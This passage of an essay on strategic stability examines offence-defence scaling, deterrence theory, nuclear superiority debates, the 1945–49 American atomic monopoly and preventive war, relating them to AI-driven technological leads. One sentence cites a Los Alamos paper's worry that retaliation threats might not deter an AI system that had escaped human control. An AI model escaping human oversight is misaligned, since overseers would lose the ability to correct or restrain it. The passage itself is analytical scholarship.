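| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

When each side has one unit of troops, the attacker sends its whole army to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. When each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker cannot bring enough troops to any one point to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that Germany's invasion of France in 1940 might have gone differently if both sides had been able to spend twice as much, since cost was apparently one reason France didn't extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium.

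They find the same pattern in the search for zero-days, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the two sides search independently. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker can again expect nine, and if each finds all 100, it has none. When both sides have the same search tools, improvements in those tools help attackers at first and defenders later.

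Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern, although it can also arise without them. The defender must be able to hold any point it fully covers, and must be able to cover every point with enough investment. With less investment, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit, and the attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through any one of them but fail if it gets through none. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way long before they form a solid wall around a ship. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile, about five out of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and about 500 out of a thousand get past a thousand. More investment on both sides then helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive swarms of drones might do better because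 drones can hover and coordinate their movements.

A 2019 paper, written when human experts still found software flaws that automated tools missed, called the short-term effect of better tools ambiguous. If both sides used similar tools, they might find the same flaws, which would help the defender. But the paper's model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that the attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender has found it. In Epoch AI's test with Firefox, an open-weight model turned published fixes into attacks on people who had not yet installed them, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption. Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix, so slow fixes would delay when more investment starts to favour defenders.

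### Equal forces and the first strike

Jervis included the advantage of moving first as a second element of the offence-defence balance, while Glaser and Kaufmann treat it separately. This advantage can decide a contest between sides that are otherwise equal. Under the square law, two forces of 100 equal units would wipe each other out. If one first destroys 30 enemy units in a surprise attack, it wins with 71 survivors, compared with 30 under the linear law.

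Two equally capable rivals can therefore be very insecure. Each must worry that the other will gain a small lead if that is enough to take everything. If a surprise attack is enough to win, each must worry about one even while they remain equal, and waiting is dangerous for both. Equal capabilities limit a leader only where small advantages do not bring total victory and the first to strike does not win. A rival that could still retaliate after a surprise attack would remove much of the reason for launching one, even if it could not win the war that followed.

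## How a weaker rival can deter a stronger one

A country that is sure to lose a war may still be able to make victory disastrous for the winner. Lanchester's laws leave this out because they cover only what armed forces do to each other. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote *Arms and Influence* (1966) about this ability. In the preface, excerpted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), he observes that destroying things is easier than creating them. A house that takes several man-years to build can burn down in an hour, and $20 billion of nuclear weapons can destroy more than $20 billion of foreign investment can create.

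A follower can limit a leader without matching its forces. Relative numbers matter for winning a war, because the follower has to overcome the leader's forces, but it can hurt the leader by getting only a few weapons past them. In the 1990s China had about 20 missiles that could reach the mainland United States. The United States had thousands of warheads, but having them would not have made the loss of several American cities more acceptable.

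### Hurting and winning

In the book's first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes the power to hurt from the power to take or hold things by force. An army can capture a bridge by force whatever its defenders want. Force also works on weeds and floods, while hurting works only on someone who can feel pain or has something to lose. Hurting gains nothing directly, so it is useful only if the victim expects it and can avoid it by giving way. A missile aimed at a city is therefore most useful as a threat, before anyone fires it.

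Deterrence also requires the threatened party to weigh costs. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats of retaliation would work on an AI system that had escaped human control, because it might not share the incentives that restrain governments.

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, and compellence uses one to bring an action about. Schelling thought compellence was usually harder. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, and the other side complies by doing nothing and can claim it never intended to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline. Giving way to it looks like defeat and may invite further demands.

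A weaker side that only wants to be left alone has an advantage, because it can achieve that by deterrence, whereas a leader that wants to rearrange the world has to compel or conquer others.

### The condition for deterrence

In its simplest form, retaliation deters an attack if

p × D > G

A threat of retaliation deters an attacker when pD > G, where p is the probability of retaliation, D is the damage it would do to the attacker, and G is what the attacker expects to gain compared with not attacking. Suppose the leader expects to gain 10 from an attack, and retaliation would do 1,000 in damage. Any chance of retaliation above 1% is then enough to deter it. If retaliation would do only 50 in damage, the chance has to be above 20%.

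G depends on what the leader thinks will happen if it waits. A leader that expects its rival to attack next year, or to overtake it for good, has more to gain from striking now, so the rival's arsenal may no longer deter it. The formula also uses the leader's estimate of p, which may be wrong.

The probability of retaliation has two parts. Some weapons must survive and reach their targets, and somebody must be willing to fire them.

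### How a small arsenal survives

Suppose the leader strikes first and destroys 95% of the follower's warheads, and its defences then stop four-fifths of the rest. Each warhead has a 1% chance of getting through. If the warheads' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n warheads gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each of a rival's warheads, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87% with 200 warheads and about 18% with 20. The attack would therefore probably fail to prevent retaliation by the larger force. To reduce the chance of any retaliation from 200 warheads to 1%, the leader would need about a 99.995% chance of stopping each one.

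The calculation depends heavily on whether the warheads succeed or fail independently. If 20 warheads are on one submarine, they will probably all survive or all be lost. In every row of this table, each warhead has a 1% chance of getting through.

| Arsenal | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 200 warheads, all independent | 87% |
| 20 warheads, all independent | 18% |
| 200 warheads in ten groups of 20, each group surviving or failing together | 10% |
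| 200 warheads that all depend on one command network | 1% |

A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can still retaliate after a first attack. States have put missiles in hardened silos, moved them around on trucks and hidden them in submarines, so that an attacker has to solve several different problems at once. A weaker rival can therefore gain more by building weapons with different vulnerabilities than by building more of the same kind. The leaders who can order retaliation, and their means of sending the order, also have to survive.

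### Whether anyone would retaliate

A country that has just lost most of its forces, and perhaps its capital, may gain nothing by destroying the attacker's cities, and could provoke a second attack. Its threat to retaliate must still be credible to deter the first. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling notes that some threats are persuasive in themselves. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first recalculated whether fighting was the right policy. Britain's decision to declare war on Germany over Poland was different, because it was a policy choice that Britain could have made differently.

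States can also arrange retaliation in advance. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. An attacker can't know what the letters say. If it weighs the damage from retaliation by its probability, it may be deterred even if it thinks retaliation is unlikely. When the damage would be a hundred times the gain from attacking, a 2% chance of retaliation is enough.

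The same threat is much less believable over something small. Few people would expect a government to start a nuclear war over a fishing boat or a stolen database. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that a stable nuclear balance might therefore make lesser conflicts more likely, since each side could trust the other not to escalate. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir near Kargil. India fought them for over two months but did not send its army across the line that divides the region.

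A technological leader could win small conventional battles, disrupt a rival's power grid for a day or take over its export markets without doing enough to make a threat of nuclear retaliation believable. The follower can respond by threatening to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls this an "asymmetric escalation" posture and argues that it leaves few opportunities for successful conventional coercion. The risk of misjudgement also restrains the leader. Generous and colleagues warn that covert pressure using AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without passing through the usual intermediate steps.

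### What nuclear superiority buys

If a small surviving force is enough to deter, one reason to pay for a larger one is that superiority might help a state get its way in a crisis. Two articles published in January 2013 reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether it does.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied whether nuclear weapons help states win concessions by threatening force. Their data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their later book, uses the same data and reports that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 16% of the time against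 targets without them, compared with 33% in all other cases.

After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers in how often their demands succeeded. Having more warheads than the target didn't help either. North Korea refused an American demand to release the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Argentina refused a British demand to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such demands fail because nuclear weapons can destroy a city or an island but not take it intact, and because a challenger rarely cares enough about the issue to accept the sanctions and isolation that using them would bring.

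Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises between 1946 and 2001. He took the outcomes from an established database of international crises, which he amended in places, and counted only a win as success, so compromise and stalemate were failures. States with the larger arsenal were more likely to win. He argues that this is because they would suffer less in a nuclear war, so they can run a greater risk of one and hold out longer, even against an opponent that can retaliate.

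This result is fragile. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013), a draft reanalysis, found that each pair appears in the data twice, once from each side, and that a coding error had understated the resulting uncertainty. In Kroenig's original analysis, a result this strong would have had about a 0.3% chance of occurring if superiority made no difference. Correcting the error raised this to about 4%, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The states with more warheads also almost always had stronger conventional forces, so it is very hard to tell which advantage helped them.

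Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning crises and having an assured second-strike capability. This fits the idea that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters more than its size, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

Each side also criticized the other's data. *Standoffs* reports that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database counts a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had made no threat against the Soviet Union. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data give "bizarre" results. In some of their statistical models, states with weaker conventional forces or no nuclear weapons do better at compellence, which he takes as a sign that something is wrong with the coding.

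Another possible explanation is that weak states threaten strong ones only when their prospects are unusually good, while a state that fears a nuclear power may give way before receiving a threat. The nuclear power's threats would then go mostly to targets that have already decided to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear states chose harder disputes. 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. But this comparison can't detect concessions made before any threat.

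Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps have neglected this problem. When states can foresee and avoid a crisis, those that go ahead are well matched in capability and commitment, so the nuclear balance does not predict who will win. The balance should matter more when a threat surprises the target, because the target has not already taken the balance into account. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) similarly argues that different crises work in different ways, which would explain why the findings change with the choice of cases.

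The two results are compatible. Nuclear weapons might give little help in compelling non-nuclear states, while the larger arsenal gives some advantage when two nuclear states confront each other. In some of Kroenig's crises, the winner was only trying to stop its opponent from doing something. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that advocates of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence when they expect weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe to extract concessions as well. *Threading the Needle* allows superiority a narrower role, in which it can help a state with weak conventional forces resist coercion, usually through last-resort threats to escalate.

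### How a leader might remove the deterrent

A leading state that could destroy all its rival's nuclear forces would not have to bargain over them. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes research finding that states have kept trying to make their rivals' forces vulnerable, even though, according to one influential theory, secure retaliatory forces should have ended the competition for nuclear advantage. During the Cold War, for example, the American navy put great effort into tracking Soviet missile submarines.

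Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is weakening the two main ways of protecting those weapons. More accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors can find forces that rely on hiding. For mobile forces, the argument depends on whether the attacker can see a launcher, recognise it and hit it before it moves away.

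In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years could therefore be as decisive as the 20 to 30 years of technological advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks in that war and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a country with that lead could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent too. Its sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If AI improves itself very quickly, he considers it plausible that a lead of a few months would be enough.

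Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do to an army, but not whether it can remove a deterrent. Even without them, Iraq refused to leave Kuwait until the coalition drove it out. Aschenbrenner's other example is Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders intercepted a reported 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. At the same interception rate, about three out of 300 nuclear weapons would get through.

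### What each method would have to overcome

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any state enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike. Submarines, mobile launchers and other forces each pose different difficulties, and the attacker would have to disable them all at nearly the same time while the defender developed countermeasures. It also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real target.

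To find submarines, a leader has to detect a signal. Light and most radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies mainly listen for sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Better software can pick out a faint sound from the noise of the sea, but it can't recover one that never reached a sensor, so the leader needs sensors close enough to hear the submarine. If a sensor can hear a submarine 10 km away, covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres takes at least 3,200 sensors. At 50 km it takes about 130. A leader with vast factories might be able to build even 3,200, but it would have to keep them working in waters where its rival could jam, destroy or deceive them.

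Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, but they can move before a missile arrives. During a missile's half-hour flight, a launcher travelling at 40 km an hour could go up to 20 km in any direction, which puts it somewhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker has to keep tracking the launcher and correct the missile's course, or strike from much closer. The defender can also use tunnels and decoys. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could make deception more effective as well as improving sensors. A state might feed misleading evidence to an enemy's systems, so better analysis would not necessarily give the enemy a clearer picture. Whether launchers stay hard to target would depend on whether detection improves faster than concealment and deception.

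Missile defence depends on telling warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. Building more interceptors helps if they fail independently. If each has a 50% chance of stopping a missile, assigning 20 to each of 200 missiles leaves about one chance in 5,000 that any missile gets through. But if a decoy diverts one interceptor, it may divert all 20. A single failure can then defeat the leader's defences, just as it can disable an arsenal that depends on one command network.

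Hitting missiles while their engines are still burning avoids most decoys, but the engines burn for only a few minutes. An American Physical Society report, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), estimated that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the earth. The rival could then add missiles at much lower cost. The obstacle is cost, which would matter less to a leader whose economy was growing as fast as Aschenbrenner expects.

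A cyberattack might avoid all these physical problems by disabling the system that sends the order to fire. This is probably the method that advanced AI could improve soonest, because it needs no new factories. But the attacker needs a way into the system, and many nuclear forces keep critical equipment off public networks. Submarine commanders who already have instructions may not need an order to fire. One successful intrusion would be enough only if every weapon depended on the same system, and the attacker would have to be almost certain that the intrusion had worked before firing anything.

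Generous and colleagues worry that defenders will adapt too slowly. The first American Columbia-class missile submarine, begun in 2020, should be ready in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up research, an attacker might find a weakness in such a force long before the defender can fix it. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, although they acknowledge that this could start an arms race. They also point out that AI might help create weapons that are hard to trace, which would leave a state not knowing whom to retaliate against.

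Both of those possibilities could also help a follower, since it needs only one means of retaliation that the leader hasn't anticipated. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against armed forces built before superintelligence. A rival a few months behind might already have advanced AI that it could use to look for weaknesses in its own submarines and command systems. The rival can also still retaliate until the leader has turned its discoveries into working, deployed systems. Laying thousands of underwater sensors or launching thousands of interceptors takes time and is hard to conceal.

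## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so no rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also had the world's largest economy, and had shown at Hiroshima and Nagasaki that it was willing to use the bomb. No other state has come so close to holding a decisive weapon alone. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb.

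### A small and clumsy arsenal

The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of the period, according to "The Soviet Union versus the United States", a chapter of the political scientist Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*.

| Year | Bombs | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

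The air force could not have dropped even the atomic bombs it had at short notice, because most existed only as parts. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for about seven bombs, none assembled, and the wartime teams that knew how to assemble them had left. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. By the middle of that year all the crews together could prepare two a day, so preparing 50 would have taken almost a month.

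From 1946 to mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb. All were B-29s based at Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. At the start of 1948 only six crews were qualified for atomic missions. Newer bombers began to arrive that June, and more than 500 aircraft could carry an atomic bomb by the end of 1949, after the monopoly had ended. When General Curtis LeMay took command of the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack on an air base in Ohio. In 303 simulated bomb runs, the typical miss was about 10,100 feet, or three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

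Few people in Washington knew the true state of the stockpile. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had material for one or two. In July 1947 military planners proposed dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, assuming they would have 100 to 200 available. President Truman learned the real figures that year, and someone who was present recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). In a 1949 speech reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Avey cites, believes that Soviet spies reported the number fairly accurately, in which case Stalin may have known more about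 the American arsenal than most American officials did.

American planners did not expect the bombs to win a war by themselves. By January 1949 they wanted to drop 133 bombs on 70 cities. A military committee estimated that an air offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and kill 2.7 million people. Holloway relates in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the committee concluded in May 1949 that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. That December, the American military chiefs approved a war plan that assumed the Soviet army would take Western Europe anyway. Under the plan, the Western allies would bomb the Soviet Union from Britain and elsewhere, then fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944.

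### The Soviet army's reach

The Soviet Union had no comparable way to hurt the United States at home, but it could threaten America's allies. According to *Sword and Shield*, a set of lecture notes, demobilization had cut the Soviet army from 12 million men in 1945 to a little over 3 million in 1947, and American forces from 10 million to about 1.5 million. But the Soviet soldiers were much nearer to Western Europe. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions there, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. American officials thought the Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in two to six months.

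Avey therefore treats the conventional balance as roughly even, although the American economy was still nearly three times the size of the Soviet one in 1949. This may overstate Soviet strength, because some American estimates exaggerated what the Soviet army could do. But even a weaker army than Washington feared could have defeated ten divisions. The United States had just fought a world war partly to keep one hostile power from controlling Europe's industry, and a preventive attack might have left Stalin in control of it.

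### What the bomb obtained in negotiations

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Among other things, he wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. Stalin decided that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". The conference ended without agreement.

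The Soviet army already occupied both countries. When Churchill met Stalin in October 1944, he had proposed dividing influence in south-eastern Europe between Britain and the Soviet Union, as the historian Sergey Radchenko recounts in ChinaTalk's *The Soviets Bid for Global Power*. Destroying Bucharest with an atomic bomb would not have given Romania a freely elected government. Communists later took full control across the region, including in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

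Historians disagree about how much the bomb affected Stalin. Herken (1980), in *The Winning Weapon*, argues that the Americans were wrong to imagine in 1946 that the bomb would be a winning weapon. Holloway thinks it made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared seeming weak. Others believe that the monopoly encouraged him to take risks, or that it hardly influenced him except by making him want a bomb. Holloway's account fits the record best, since Stalin was stubborn where his army was already in place and cautious almost everywhere else. In August 1945, for example, he asked for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet military then forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido.

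The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 is weaker evidence of American nuclear influence than it first appears. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and stayed after the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946. Iran complained to the United Nations with American support, and by May the troops had left. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil agreement, so Stalin may have thought he was leaving with what he wanted. But when Iran went back on the agreement, he did not send the troops back, which suggests that he was avoiding a confrontation. He also dropped his demands for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits when Turkey refused them with American and British backing. It is unclear how much of this caution was due to the bomb, because the Soviet Union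 had lost well over 20 million people in the war and had good reason to avoid another.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to end the monopoly by agreement. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to begin by banning and destroying existing bombs, and in December it declined to endorse Baruch's plan.

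Each government asked the other to give up its protection first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Even under a fair agreement, only the United States would have had experience building a bomb.

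Craig and Radchenko argue that the bomb itself pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards confrontation, because Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use it against him and he would do whatever it took to build his own. Critics of Baruch blame his terms more, especially the loss of the veto. The timing supports Craig and Radchenko on Stalin's determination to build a bomb, since he ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented his terms.

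### The Berlin blockade

The most direct challenge came in 1948. The United States, Britain and France occupied part of Berlin, which was deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. On 24 June the Soviet Union, which had already closed the roads, cut their rail and river links to the city. The three powers were preparing to turn their own zones into a West German state, which Stalin regarded as a serious threat. He hoped to force them either to negotiate about Germany as a whole or to leave Berlin.

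The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, but Avey argues that it affected how far Stalin was prepared to go. Western aircraft flew supplies into Berlin for almost a year, and Soviet forces never seriously interfered, though they could have jammed the radars the aircraft depended on. Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed the air routes, and the Soviets let a good deal of trade continue between the Western sectors and the surrounding Soviet zone. After the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

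McCauley's *Cold War 1949–1953* describes the blockade as a defensive move by Stalin, whose advisers had not foreseen that aircraft could supply West Berlin. That explains why he began the blockade, but not why he let the aircraft keep flying once they were defeating it. Fear of war explains his restraint, though Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders discussing an American nuclear strike when they made decisions about Berlin. He relies on what they said about the bomb at other times. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff worried about what the United States could do to Soviet cities with just 10 or 15 bombs.

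The only American attempt to signal a nuclear threat seems to have achieved little. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and the Soviet leaders probably knew this. They already expected the United States to use the bomb if war broke out, so they learned nothing new from the deployment.

Avey thinks the same reasoning explains why other states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. A nuclear power will probably save its weapons for a serious threat, so a weak opponent can fight for limited aims, as Egypt did when it attacked Israel in 1973. A strong opponent has to be more careful. The United States could have lost all of Europe in a war with the Soviet Union, so Stalin had more reason to expect a nuclear response than the ruler of a weaker state would have had.

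This theory requires the weaker side to know roughly what would provoke its opponent. Mehta, in *Book Review Roundtable*, doubts that leaders can judge this reliably in a crisis. Ariel Petrovics, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that the United States is the nuclear power in nearly all of Avey's main cases and may be unusually restrained.

### Proposals for an ultimatum or a war

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before losing it. The best known was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Blackwell explains in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* that Russell's main aim was to make a nuclear world war impossible, not to bring democracy to Russia. He wanted the threat to lead to a world government. He later said he had expected the Russians to give way, but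 that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine, he asked why, if people wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, they should not do it today. The remark probably dates from around 1950, after the monopoly had ended, but it rests on the same reasoning, that if war is coming and the enemy is getting stronger, every delay makes it worse.

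George Quester takes these arguments seriously in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). A war in the late 1940s would have involved a few dozen crude bombs, all on one side, whereas a later war might have involved hydrogen bombs on both. Suppose a preventive attack would have killed 2.7 million people, as the American committee estimated, and a later war would have killed 200 million. Even a 2% chance of the later war would have meant more expected deaths than the attack.

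But the 2.7 million deaths were only those from bombing. A war would also have included a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and years of fighting to reverse it. The calculation also holds only if one war would have been enough, and Quester himself judges that a preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution. Bombers could burn cities, but keeping the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb would have required inspectors or soldiers at mines, factories and laboratories across the largest country in the world. Germany had invaded it with more than 3 million men in 1941 and failed. American planners hoped to have 80 divisions after two years of mobilisation, and the government's war aims, set out in November 1948, required neither unconditional surrender nor an occupation. Even a successful war on those terms could have left a Soviet government with strong reasons to resume work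 on the bomb.

Quester's main explanation is moral and political. He argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. In 1945 Russell trusted the United States to enforce a peace because it was less imperialistic than other powers, but he saw that this also made it unlikely to destroy Soviet cities to do so. Truman's decisions in 1948 are evidence of this restraint. In May he asked for a war plan that did not rely on atomic bombs, partly because the American people might not allow their use "for aggressive purposes". Four months later he approved a policy of being ready to use them, but only in a war that the United States did not intend to start.

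It is hard to tell how much this restraint mattered, because Truman never had to choose between his principles and an easy victory. His advisers told him that a war would be long and would begin with the loss of Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last for several more years, so the decision did not seem urgent.

### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In March 1948, an American military intelligence committee had judged that this could happen in 1950 at the earliest and would most probably happen in 1953. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* describes how the test came without any warning from American intelligence. The government learned of it from radioactive dust that an aircraft collected over the Pacific. During the war, General Leslie Groves alone had controlled American intelligence about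 the German bomb project, and it had correctly found that the Germans were far behind. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, reports the historian Vince Houghton's claim that the effort against the Soviet Union failed because nobody centralised it in the same way.

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, passed details of its design to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It could not have saved much more, because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Its scientists had the design from 1945 but tested their bomb 20 months after the government's deadline.

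The Soviet test ended the monopoly but did not make the two sides equal. Holloway notes that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December. In 1950 it had about five bombs and the United States had 299. Stalin did not immediately become bolder. Less than four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to invade the South. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, but Holloway attributes this more to the Communist victory in China than to the bomb.

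### What a longer monopoly might have allowed

The American experience shows that a state can have a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon and still fail to get its way, even against a poorer rival that has just survived a devastating war. The United States never tried to use its monopoly to dominate the world, so its experience does not show that it could not have done so. The arsenal was small partly because plutonium was hard to make and partly because the country had returned to peacetime life. A government set on conquest would have kept its assembly teams together and produced bombs as fast as it could.

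The monopoly also ended just as the arsenal was becoming formidable. The United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons in 1955 and more than 18,000 in 1960. A single hydrogen bomb it tested in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, more than three times the yield of its entire 1949 stockpile. Much of this growth was a response to the Soviet test and the Korean War, so it might have been slower if the monopoly had continued. But if the Soviet Union had still had no bomb in 1955, the United States could have destroyed it within days, before the Soviet army could have conquered much of Europe. The United States would still have had trouble occupying the country, but it could have made its threats without expecting a long war.

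The time it takes to make a new technology usable in quantity therefore matters as much as the time rivals take to copy it. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up, and the United States had fewer than 50 bombs for most of that period. A rival four years behind would have much less protection if the leader could produce its decisive weapon in large numbers within months. It would have even less if, unlike the Soviet Union, it had no army within reach of something vital to the leader.

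## Stopping a rival before it gains a monopoly

In the late 1940s some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it could end their country's nuclear monopoly. A follower may instead attack to stop a leader from gaining a monopoly. Political scientists call a war preventive if a state starts it because it expects to be weaker later. A follower that does not think the leader is hostile now may still have reason to attack if it is unsure what the leader will do once nobody can resist it.

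### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and property, so two states would usually do better to agree on whatever division they expect a war to produce. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives reasons why they sometimes fail to. One is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later be able to break without penalty. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war through this problem even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

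Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period's prize at nine-tenths of this one's (a discount factor of 0.9). By fighting now, the follower can secure 0.4 of the prize in each period from now on. From the next period, the leader will be unbeatable. Fighting is therefore worth

0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9² + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4

The leader can offer the follower at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. It can't credibly promise more later, because once it is unbeatable it will have no reason to give the follower anything. Fighting is worth 4 to the follower, so it fights.

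This war destroys a fifth of the prize for ever if the leader also ends up with 0.4 in each period. Both sides would gain if the leader instead gave the follower 0.45 in every period, which would be worth 4.5 to the follower and 5.5 to the leader. The leader may sincerely want this bargain, but the follower turns it down because nothing would stop the leader from breaking it later.

A slower shift need not lead to war. Suppose the share that the follower could secure by fighting falls by 0.08 in each period, reaching zero after five. The leader could give the follower the whole prize in each of those five periods. That would be worth about 4.1 to the follower, slightly more than fighting, and the follower would never gain by deciding to fight partway through. The leader would then keep the whole prize from that point on, so avoiding war would not preserve any balance between them.

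### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

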